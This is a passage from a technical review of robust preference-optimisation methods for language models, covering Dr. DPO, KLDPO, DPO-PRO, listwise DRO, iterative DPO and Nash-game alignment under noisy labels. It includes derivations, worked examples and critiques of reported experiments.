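|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.293 | 0.368 | 0.493 | 0.592 |
| Average "flipped" weight, flipped labels | 0.074 | 0.179 | 0.401 | 0.554 |
| Average "flipped" weight, untouched labels | 0.275 | 0.354 | 0.421 | 0.434 |

An AUROC of 0.293 is worse than chance, because an untouched label looked more suspicious than a flipped one about 71% of the time. Random corrections would have fallen equally on both kinds of label, but these fell mostly on untouched labels and left the flipped ones in place.

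Cho and colleagues present the rise to 0.592 as a sign that the weights respond to corruption, and caution that some of the unflipped labels may already be wrong. Such errors would move a working detector's score towards 0.5, but would not alone take it below 0.5. A likelier explanation for a score below 0.5 is that the model favours the worse answer on many hard pairs, so a flipped label agrees with the model and looks correct. The score may improve when more labels are flipped because the flips then extend to easier pairs.

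RE-PO can fail in the same way. If the model gives the better answer only a 20% chance and the annotator's reliability is 0.8, a correct label gets a w of 0.5 and a flipped one gets 0.94. If an expert labelled only such pairs, all of them correctly, their estimated reliability would fall to 0.5 after one full update and, if the model did not change in between, to 0.2 after the next. From then on, the expert's correct labels would train the model towards the worse answers. Labels from other experts on the same pairs could reveal the mistake, but more labels from the same expert would only make the low estimate look more certain.

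## Dr. DPO and worst-case training over nearby data

RE-PO and PLC-DPO estimate which labels are wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes no such estimate. It trains the model for the worst member of an ambiguity set around the training data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\;D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(m)\big].$$

Here P̂ is the training data, D is a measure of distance, ρ is the radius of the set and ℓ(m) is the DPO loss. If the real distribution lies inside the set, the model's loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

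The choice of distance determines which changes to the data the set allows. A set defined by KL divergence from the data contains only reweightings of the existing pairs. Total variation distance limits how much probability can move but not where it goes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for shifts in prompts. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far each example moves. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the choice of set matters as well as its radius, and that protection against one kind of shift does not extend to others.

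### The standard worst case on four pairs

Suppose a dataset has four pairs. Three have correct labels and margins of 2, and the fourth has a wrong label and a margin of −2. The DPO loss is 0.13 on each correct pair and 2.13 on the mislabelled one. An adversary trying to maximise the average loss would put more weight on the mislabelled pair.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ(m)/τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius. At τ = 1, the mislabelled pair's share of the weight rises from 25% to 71%. DPO's own gradient weight, σ(−m), is also larger for that pair, so the pair's share of the total gradient weight rises from 71% under DPO to 95% under KLDPO.

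KLDPO is meant for a different problem, where users' preferences differ from the annotators'. A high-loss pair may then represent people the model serves badly, so giving it extra weight makes sense. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO's performance fell sharply as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO's stayed stable.

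This protection comes with a weaker statistical guarantee, because the proved bound on the error in KLDPO's parameters shrinks only as N^(−1/4), compared with N^(−1/2) for DPO. KLDPO's bound also measures the distance to the best parameters for the worst case, not to those that match the true reward.

### Deriving Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced Dr. DPO ("Distributionally Robustifying DPO") in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2025. They describe it as training against worst-case pairs, but its formula does the opposite.

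The derivation starts from h = log σ(m), the log-likelihood of a label, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The method looks for weights w on the N pairs that maximise the average of h while staying close to equal weights in KL divergence. With a price β′ on that divergence, the problem is

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i h_i-\beta'\sum_i w_i\log(N w_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero makes w proportional to exp(h/β′), which equals σ(m)^(1/β′). Substituting these weights back and reversing the sign gives the loss:

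$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\left(\frac1N\sum_i \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\right).$$

The weight therefore rises with the margin. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12, a pair with a margin of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of −2 at the default β′ = 1. For other values of β′, the ratio is e^(2/β′), which is about 55 at β′ = 0.5 and 2.7 at β′ = 2. In the four-pair example, the mislabelled pair's share of the weight falls from 25% to 4%.

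Dr. DPO differs from KLDPO because of the sign. KLDPO maximises a loss, which finds the nearby data that the model fits worst, whereas Dr. DPO maximises a log-likelihood, which finds the nearby data that the model fits best. On the four pairs, with β′ and τ both 1, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.37, the average DPO loss is 0.63 and the worst-case loss is 1.08. A worst-case loss can never be below the average, because the ambiguity set includes the original data.

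In the paper's example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, which add up to −1.1. Reweighting them with β′ = 0.1 raises the total to −0.2. Wu and colleagues call the new weights a worst-case distribution, even though they improve the fit.

Dr. DPO's best-case formula suits wrong labels better than its worst-case description does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that distributionally robust optimisation plans for the worst case because it prepares for a change that happens after training. Label errors happen before training, so a learner can instead look for the clean data that probably lay behind the observed data, which calls for a best case.

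Training on the best case has no automatic guarantee, however. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, point out that an outlier cannot be told apart from a genuine rare example without assumptions about the clean data. Dr. DPO in effect relies on the model's current preferences being mostly right, as ROPO does when it discards disputed pairs. If the model has learned a systematic bias from the labels, Dr. DPO reinforces it. This may explain why Dr. DPO did worse than DPO when Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% or more of the labels according to answer length.

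### What the default setting does

At β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(m). The logarithm does not move the minimum, so the loss has the same minimiser as the average of σ(−m), the term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss. With unlimited data, uniform flips therefore do not change the minimiser of either one, but both minimisers assign probability 1 to the majority label, however small the majority.

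The gradient weight is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same for m and −m. In the earlier example with margins of 3 and −3, the flipped pairs therefore contribute 20% of the gradient weight, equal to their share of the data, compared with 83% under DPO.

These results apply to an average over the whole dataset, but the published code averages over each training batch. With one pair per batch, Dr. DPO is identical to DPO.

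### A theorem with the wrong sign

Wu and colleagues state that the loss on any distribution in their ambiguity set is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. In their proof, they bound the log-likelihood from above and then treat it as a loss without reversing its sign. Restoring the minus sign turns the result into a lower bound on the loss.

A large dataset with the same proportions as the four pairs is a counterexample. Its Dr. DPO loss is 0.37. Removing all the mislabelled pairs requires a KL radius of 0.29, but a set of that radius also contains a reweighting in which 60% of the pairs are mislabelled and the average DPO loss is 1.33, far above the supposed limit.

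### Dr. DPO under random flips

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues with some of the labels reversed at random, then measured how often the model favoured the preferred answer in the test data.

| Accuracy at flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
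| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate of the three at every flip rate. It led DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points at 40%, so most of the lead existed without added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead without added flips to errors already in the dataset, but as with ROPO, it could also come from stronger preferences.

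The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. In a second comparison, at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO's win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Reversing labels should not improve a model, and accuracy fell over the same range, so these win rates are weak evidence about robustness. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so its higher win rate did not come simply from moving further from that model.

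On the TL;DR summaries, apparently without added label flips, Dr. DPO won 71.3% of comparisons and DPO won 46.7% at a sampling temperature of 0.5. DPO's strong KL penalty (β = 0.5), the same as in ROPO's tests on this dataset, may again have lowered its win rate.

### DPO-PRO: uncertainty about the label alone

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a developer usually controls the prompts and answers, so only the labels need protection. Their method, DPO-PRO, does train for a worst case. For each pair, it starts from an estimate q of the probability that y₁ is better than y₂, and lets an adversary change it to p. If m is the margin in favour of y₁, the inner problem is

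$$\max_{p\in[0,1]}\; p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The objective is a straight line in p, so the solution lies at one end of the permitted range. If the model favours y₁, the adversary lowers p to q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or to zero if that is negative. If the model favours y₂, p rises by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1. Because ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, the result is the DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the margin. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, this is

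$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PRO}}=q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The penalty is largest when opinion is evenly split and disappears when q is 0 or 1. DPO-PRO is therefore the same as ordinary DPO when a dataset has one label per pair and the developer treats that label as certain, so a wrong label has its full effect. The method needs either several votes per pair, scores from a reward model, or probabilities from an AI judge. For single labels, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them first, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.9.

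The next table shows what each method learns from unlimited data, where q is the observed label frequency. The KL worst case is KLDPO's objective with τ = 1.

| True preference for y₁ | Flip rate | DPO | KL worst case | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 53% | 50% | 62% | 100% |
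| 90% | 20% | 74% | 63% | 60% | 89% | 100% |

Flipped labels weaken the preferences a model learns, and both worst-case methods weaken them further, much as conservative DPO does. Dr. DPO strengthens them instead. With β′ = 2 and 20% of labels flipped, it roughly restores the true preferences, but at the same β′ it exaggerates them when the labels are clean.

Kim and colleagues describe DPO-PRO as less conservative than earlier robust versions of DPO, including Dr. DPO. This is true of versions that guard against an adversary who can also reweight prompts and answers, if the distance measure and radius are the same, because that adversary can make every change DPO-PRO allows and more. But the description doesn't fit Dr. DPO, which makes the model more confident than DPO does.

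### DPO-PRO in experiments

Kim and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to supply the preference probabilities. They mixed each probability with its reverse to simulate flipped labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

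| Win rate (reward model / GPT-4o-mini) | 0% flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% / 43.8% | 28.2% / 36.2% | 21.8% / 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% / 44.9% | 29.1% / 38.8% | 21.4% / 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% / 43.2% | 27.8% / 35.2% | 22.0% / 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% / 40.3% | 27.0% / 33.5% | 24.1% / 28.0% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at 30% flips it ranked below both DPO and Dr. DPO. It led at 60% flips, where most labels favour the worse response and a true preference of 90% appears as 42%. A method that learns less from such labels does less damage, so this lead is not evidence that DPO-PRO recovers correct preferences from noisy labels.

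Dr. DPO led when 30% of the labels were flipped, even though the batches contained only two pairs. If Kim and colleagues computed its loss on each batch, as the published code does, Dr. DPO could shift weight only between those two pairs.

They also tested a public-health task in which Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from health workers. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. Without flips, the order was reversed, and DPO won 55.0%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. Nothing in the theory explains why noisier labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so this result needs replication.

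### Robust training on ranked lists

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) extends worst-case training to datasets that rank several answers to each prompt. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which each answer's probability of taking first place depends on the answers' scores, second place is filled the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. An answer's score is β log(π_θ/π_ref), so with two answers the loss reduces to DPO's.

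The adversary can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other ranking. All of it goes to the ranking with the highest loss, which gives

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell.$$

Ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but the researchers prove that the worst ranking lists the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest, so it can be found by sorting the scores.

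With two answers, the loss becomes ℓ(m) + ρ max(0, m). For positive margins, this is conservative DPO with ρ in place of the flip rate. For negative margins, it is plain DPO, so a wrong label that the model disagrees with keeps its full weight. The correction limits confidence but does not identify errors. For example, at ρ = 0.05, no single label can push the margin above 2.9.

For a fixed dataset and log-linear policies, the expected gap between the robust loss after T training steps and its minimum is guaranteed to shrink as 1/√T. With four answers, features and parameters of length at most 1, and no sampling noise, the bound is 16/√T, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 25,600 steps. The guarantee does not bound the true reward. If the current policy generates the lists, the researchers prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be the global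 minimum.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the model's ranking and the clean one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. "Near-tie" errors swap the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, and "top-rank" errors move a lower-ranked answer into first place.

| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, no correction | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.10 |
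|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with near-tie errors | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 40% with top-rank errors | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% with top-rank errors | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Using the full ranking explains most of the lead over DPO. At ρ = 0.05, the correction made the result 0.015 worse on clean data and 0.008 better at 40% noise of either kind, a gain too small to be convincing without error bars. The clearest gain came when every training ranking had a top-rank error. At ρ = 0.10, the correction made the result worse in every row. KLDPO did worse than DPO in both rows with top-rank errors, as expected from a method that gives more weight to high-loss pairs.

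### Choosing the radius

None of these papers sets the radius from an estimated error rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default and found that smaller values worked better with more noise. Kim and colleagues compared three values of ρ on UltraFeedback. Wu, Qian and colleagues say their radius needs tuning, and in their experiments with freshly generated lists, the radius that scored best with GPT-4 as the judge was 0.02 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Other work complicates the choice. *TPO* (2026) has separate radii for shifts in user groups, prompts and labels, while *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies worst-case training to games between policies.

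Whether 20% random flips fall inside the ambiguity set depends on the method. In Dr. DPO, the effective radius varies with the margins even when β′ is fixed. At the start of training, all margins are zero and all weights are equal, so the radius is zero. With margins of 3 on correct pairs and −3 on flipped ones, β′ = 1 corresponds to a KL radius of 0.17, and the flipped pairs' share of the weight drops from 20% to about 1%. Removing them completely would require a radius of 0.22.

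We calculate that, after 20% of labels are flipped, DPO-PRO's set still contains true preferences of up to 61% for ρ = 0.008, 71% for ρ = 0.03 and 86% for ρ = 0.1. Clearer preferences fall outside the set, even though flips distort them most. The listwise radius of 0.05 is also too small, because correcting a wrong ranking would require moving all of its probability.

A larger radius would bring the true preference into the set, but it would not help the model learn it. Suppose everyone prefers y₁ and 20% of labels flip, so that y₁ wins 80% of the observed comparisons. DPO-PRO's set must have ρ = 0.25 to include the true value of 100%. The set then also extends down to 60%, and the model learns a 60% preference. Its loss is at most 0.67 anywhere in the set, compared with at most 0.78 for DPO, which learns 80%. On the true preference, however, the loss is 0.51 for DPO-PRO and 0.22 for DPO.

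## Repeated rounds of fresh preference data

Most of the methods so far train on a fixed dataset, but iterative DPO collects new data during training. In each round, the current model writes two or more answers to every prompt, a person or another model labels the better one, and DPO trains the model on the new pairs. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. In the usual version, it also becomes the next round's reference model, which resets every margin to zero. Developers use the same loop for reasoning tasks.

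### How rounds help and how errors carry over

Fresh answers improve coverage. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer once in a thousand attempts. If it writes two answers per prompt, only one pair in 500 contains both the good answer and a different one. If the first round raises the good answer's probability to 5%, almost one pair in ten contains both in the second round.

Wrong labels can reverse this. If they cut a good answer's probability from 50% to 2%, the share of pairs that compare it with another answer falls from half to about 4%. Even if every later label is correct, few of them can help restore the answer's probability.

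Moving the reference model also lets the effects of labels add up. A DPO round that learns reward r multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), up to normalisation. If T rounds learn the same reward, the result is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is what a single round would give with β divided by T. The KL penalty therefore limits the size of each step but not the total distance.

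This accumulation can help when labels are flipped at random. With unlimited labels, 20% of them flipped, a 90% preference adds 1.05 to the log-odds in each round, so two rounds nearly reach the 2.2 that one round of correct labels would add. Consistent errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly favours an answer 74% of the time, three rounds turn an even split into a 96% preference for it.

### Three rounds with flipped labels

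In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured the effect of noise over three rounds with Llama-3.2-3B. The first round used 12,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH dataset. In later rounds, the current model wrote new answers and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. In every round, Fu and Xue swapped the preferred and rejected answers in each pair with probability p, the flip rate. GPT-4.1-nano compared the model's answers from before and after preference training.

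Fu and Xue propose TPMM-DPO, which replaces the reference model with a merger of the models from all rounds so far. The first round is the same for both methods.

| Win rate at flip rate p | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both methods | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Round 2, iterative DPO | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Round 3, iterative DPO | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
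| Round 2, TPMM-DPO | 66.1% | 62.9% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| Round 3, TPMM-DPO | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

Without flipped labels, iterative DPO improved in every round. At p = 70%, it got worse in every round. Fu and Xue take this as a sign that noise builds up, but most labels at that rate favour the worse answer, so a model that learns from them successfully should get worse. At p = 50%, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell by only 1.6 points over three rounds, about one standard error for a test of 1,000 prompts.

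The columns for flip rates below 50% give better evidence that the harm builds up over rounds. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's win rate was 5.2 points lower than without flips in the first round, 6.6 points lower in the second and 10.7 points lower in the third. With 10% flipped, the win rate fell slightly between the second and third rounds, and on prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue give no UltraFeedback results without flips, so some of that fall may be overoptimisation that would have occurred anyway.

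The merged reference model is a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t} a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1.$$

Fu and Xue freeze the models and train only the weights a_t, so that the merged model best fits a set of preference pairs. An extra term rewards spreading the weight over several models. With 10% of the labels flipped, the final win rate was 68.4%. Without the extra term, the weight tended to collapse onto one model, and the win rate fell to 63.0%. Simple averaging gave 63.7%, less than the 65.9% from rDPO, which corrects the loss.

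Merging improved the results but did not make them less sensitive to noise. After three rounds, TPMM-DPO led iterative DPO by 6.9 points with no flipped labels, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Between no flips and 30%, TPMM-DPO lost 11.9 points, slightly more than the 10.7 lost by iterative DPO. If the labels share a consistent error, the learned weights may also be highest for the models that have learned that error most strongly.

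### Online DPO-COV: seeking unfamiliar answers

A model that only samples its own answers may never try a rare good one. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove how costly this can be for INPO, an iterative method that treats alignment as a game. In their worst-case example, the learned policy stays at least a constant distance from the solution, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

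$$4n(T+1) \;\le\; \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. Here β weighs the KL penalty against a win rate between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 900 million samples could pass without real progress. At β = 0.1, the condition never holds and the result says nothing. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by also sampling from rival policies chosen to expose poorly covered answers, but they assume that the labels follow the true preferences.

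Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, address exploration and corruption together in the online version of DPO-COV. Each round samples one answer from the current model and one, y_ref, from the original reference model. After a labeller compares them, the method trains the next policy on all the comparisons so far. The loss for each comparison is

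$$-\log\sigma(m'+\hat\xi)+\lambda\hat\xi+\beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x),$$

with the same length-adjusted margin m′ and estimated label shift ξ̂ as in the offline version.

The last term has the opposite sign to the pessimistic term in offline DPO-COV. Minimising it lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, whether they won or lost, and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this optimism because the term favours rewards under which the best policy gains a lot over the reference model. If an unfamiliar answer is bad, correct labels in later rounds will show that. Pessimism is safer in offline training because there are no later rounds.

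### What Theorem 2 assumes about corruption

The theorem for online DPO-COV uses the same reward bound R and the same range of λ as the offline one. Each round adds one comparison, so T is also the size of the dataset. The method outputs the policy from a randomly chosen round. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the expected gap is at most

$$37\,(3+e^{R})\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{G_{\mathrm{on}}}{T}\left[\|\xi^*\|_1+\log\frac{4T\,|\mathcal N_{1/T}|}{\delta}\right]}.$$

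The coefficient G_on replaces the offline measure of coverage. It is small if one policy gives reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy favours. For example, if the candidates include a policy that spreads its probability evenly over ten possible answers, G_on is at most 10. G_on is a property of the policy class, so the theorem does not require good coverage in advance.

The total corruption, ‖ξ*‖₁, now includes the shifts from all rounds. Chen and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithms, if this total grows no faster than log T. This limit is severe, because a total equal to log T would allow only two labels with shifts of size 6 among a million. As in the offline theorem, the corruption term does not shrink if a fixed share of each round's labels is corrupt. Here it rises slowly with more rounds because it is multiplied by log T.

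The prescribed η again depends on the total corruption, which here includes corruption in future labels. Every estimated shift is again zero, so the guarantee comes from optimism and bounded rewards.

The constants are also large. With R = 2, δ = 0.05, clean labels, G_on = 1 and a single candidate reward function, the bound falls below 2, the largest possible difference in reward, only after more than 300 million comparisons.

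Chen and colleagues tested the online method over three rounds without adding noise. An 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled pairs of new answers, and the researchers mixed these pairs with half of the original dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method scored 7.87%, plain online DPO 6.58% and the version with only optimism 6.23%. The full method's lead over DPO was again about one standard error. Fresh data added little, since the full method and DPO each scored within 0.3 points of their offline results.

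### Alignment as a game between policies

Bradley-Terry gives every answer a single reward, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. If a model always gives the same one of these answers, a rival can choose another that usually beats it.

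A different goal is to find a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can win more often by changing only its own policy. Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of comparisons against any rival. In the example, this policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

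Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, applied this idea to language models with a method called SPPO. In each round, the current policy π_t writes answers and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers. The ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big),$$

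where η is a step size. SPPO approximates this by training the model with a squared loss. With 60,000 prompts and a labeller of only 0.4 billion parameters, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Mistral-7B to 28.5% and that of Llama-3-8B to 38.8%, gains of more than 11 points.

Under the ideal update, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. On the three-answer example, Liu and colleagues found that SPPO kept circling the equilibrium, while iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time.

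COMAL avoids the circling by solving an easier game, which adds a KL penalty for each policy's divergence from the reference model. It then uses the solution as the new reference model and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that no step increases the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium, and that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that every penalised game is solved exactly and that there is an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the starting model could write.

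The COMAL paper trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds. COMAL's best model beat the best model from every other method, with win rates from 51.3% against INPO to 74.5% against the starting model. The same preference model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test could not show whether wrong labels had made any method's models worse.

### Unbeatable is not the same as resistant to bad labels

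Liu and colleagues call a policy robust if it wins at least half of its comparisons with any competing policy. This robustness to competitors holds only under the preference function used in training.

With unlimited data, uniform flips are harmless here because they shrink every advantage in the game by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. With a KL penalty, the flips do change the equilibrium, because the penalty becomes stronger relative to the preferences.

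Errors in particular comparisons can break the guarantee. Suppose the labels in the three-answer example show A beating C 60% of the time instead of the true 80%. The equilibrium policy for these labels gives A, B and C with probabilities 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. No rival beats this policy under the labels, but under the true preferences a rival that always gives A beats it 59% of the time.

### An ambiguity set over preferences

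*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, from October 2026, combines the two kinds of robustness by training a policy against the worst rival and against the worst preference function in an ambiguity set. Dr. DPO's ambiguity set instead contains reweighted data.

For a prompt with a finite list of answers, let P̂_ij be the estimated probability that answer i beats answer j. The ambiguity set contains every table of probabilities P_ij that satisfies

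$$\sum_{i<j}\left[P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{\hat P_{ij}}+(1-P_{ij})\log\frac{1-P_{ij}}{1-\hat P_{ij}}\right]\le\rho.$$

The sum is a KL divergence, and all the pairs share one budget ρ. Changing a 52% preference to 48% uses only 0.003 of the budget, while reducing an 80% preference to an even split uses 0.22. An adversary can therefore reverse a narrow majority with little of the budget, so the robust policy should not depend on one.

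The method maximises the policy's win rate against the least favourable rival, under the least favourable preferences in the set, with KL penalties for both the policy and its rival. Ignoring the penalties, this worst-case win rate is a lower bound on the policy's win rate against any rival, provided the true preferences are in the set. The bound cannot exceed 50%, because a rival could copy the policy.

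Covering label noise can require a large radius. If flipping 20% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 74%, restoring it takes a radius of 0.08. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and restoring preferences of this strength in all of them would take a radius of 2.3, far larger than any in the paper's experiments.

### The four-player game

Finding the worst case exactly is hard, because the best choice of preferences depends on the rival and the reverse. Robust Nash Alignment therefore solves a proxy game with four players:

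- a leader, which is the policy in training;
- a rival policy;
- an adversary that changes the preferences;
- a price γ for those changes.

The payoff is the leader's penalised win rate plus γ(D − ρ), where D is the sum in the formula above. The leader maximises it, while the rival and the adversary minimise it. The weight γ is also chosen to maximise it, so γ rises when the adversary exceeds its budget ρ, which increases the penalty on further changes.

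In the exact problem, the Lagrange multiplier can depend on the rival's choice, but in the proxy it is set before the rival moves, which can only hurt the leader. The proxy's value therefore exceeds the true worst case by at most a small error, which comes from keeping every preference probability between δ and 1 − δ.

All four players update at once. Ordinary gradient steps can make them circle, so each player extrapolates from its last two gradients, and the output is the leader's average policy over T steps. Ignoring logarithms, the theorem bounds the shortfall from the best worst-case value by

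$$\frac{C}{\delta T}+\delta+\rho\,\gamma_{\min},$$

where C depends on the other settings and γ_min is the lowest permitted price. For a fixed δ, the first term shrinks as 1/T. Setting δ to about 1/√T also removes the second term in the limit and gives the stated rate of 1/√T.

The third term does not shrink with more steps. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty, so this term is at least ρ/(4τ). One of the paper's experiments uses ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which makes this lower bound 1, the whole range of a win rate. Raising τ to 1 would lower the bound to 0.05, but against any fixed rival the best policy could then change the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor of at most 2.7.

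The paper states that the third term disappears under the further assumption that the best price is at least γ_min for every combination of leader and rival. This assumption cannot hold as stated. When the rival copies the leader, the win rate is 50% whatever the preferences are, so the adversary has nothing to gain and the best price is zero. The 1/√T rate therefore describes convergence only to within ργ_min of the optimum.

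### Tests of Robust Nash Alignment

The paper acknowledges that none of its experiments verifies the theorem. The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts, each with three answers. The preferences among the answers formed a cycle, and one of them was held by only a narrow majority. Training solved the worst-case problem exactly instead of using the four-player algorithm. At ρ = 0.2, the robust policy's worst-case value was 0.001 below the optimum, compared with 0.032 for NashMD, a game method that treats the estimated preferences as correct. Too large a radius did harm, as a policy trained at ρ = 0.4 was worse than NashMD on average when the preferences could change by only 0.05 or 0.1.

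The second experiment ranked eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts. Three simulated groups preferred detailed, short or balanced text, and training used their average preference. The evaluation varied the mix of groups at random. At every combination of radii, the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with NashMD under at least 77% of the mixes. This measure does not show the size of the advantage.

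The smallest training radius, 0.01, gave the best results. A method with a radius this small should behave much like one with no ambiguity set, so part of the lead may have come from something other than protection against uncertain preferences.

The last experiment fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries, using a sampled version of the algorithm. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 prompts.

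| Win rate of the robust policy against NashMD | DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| ρ = 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

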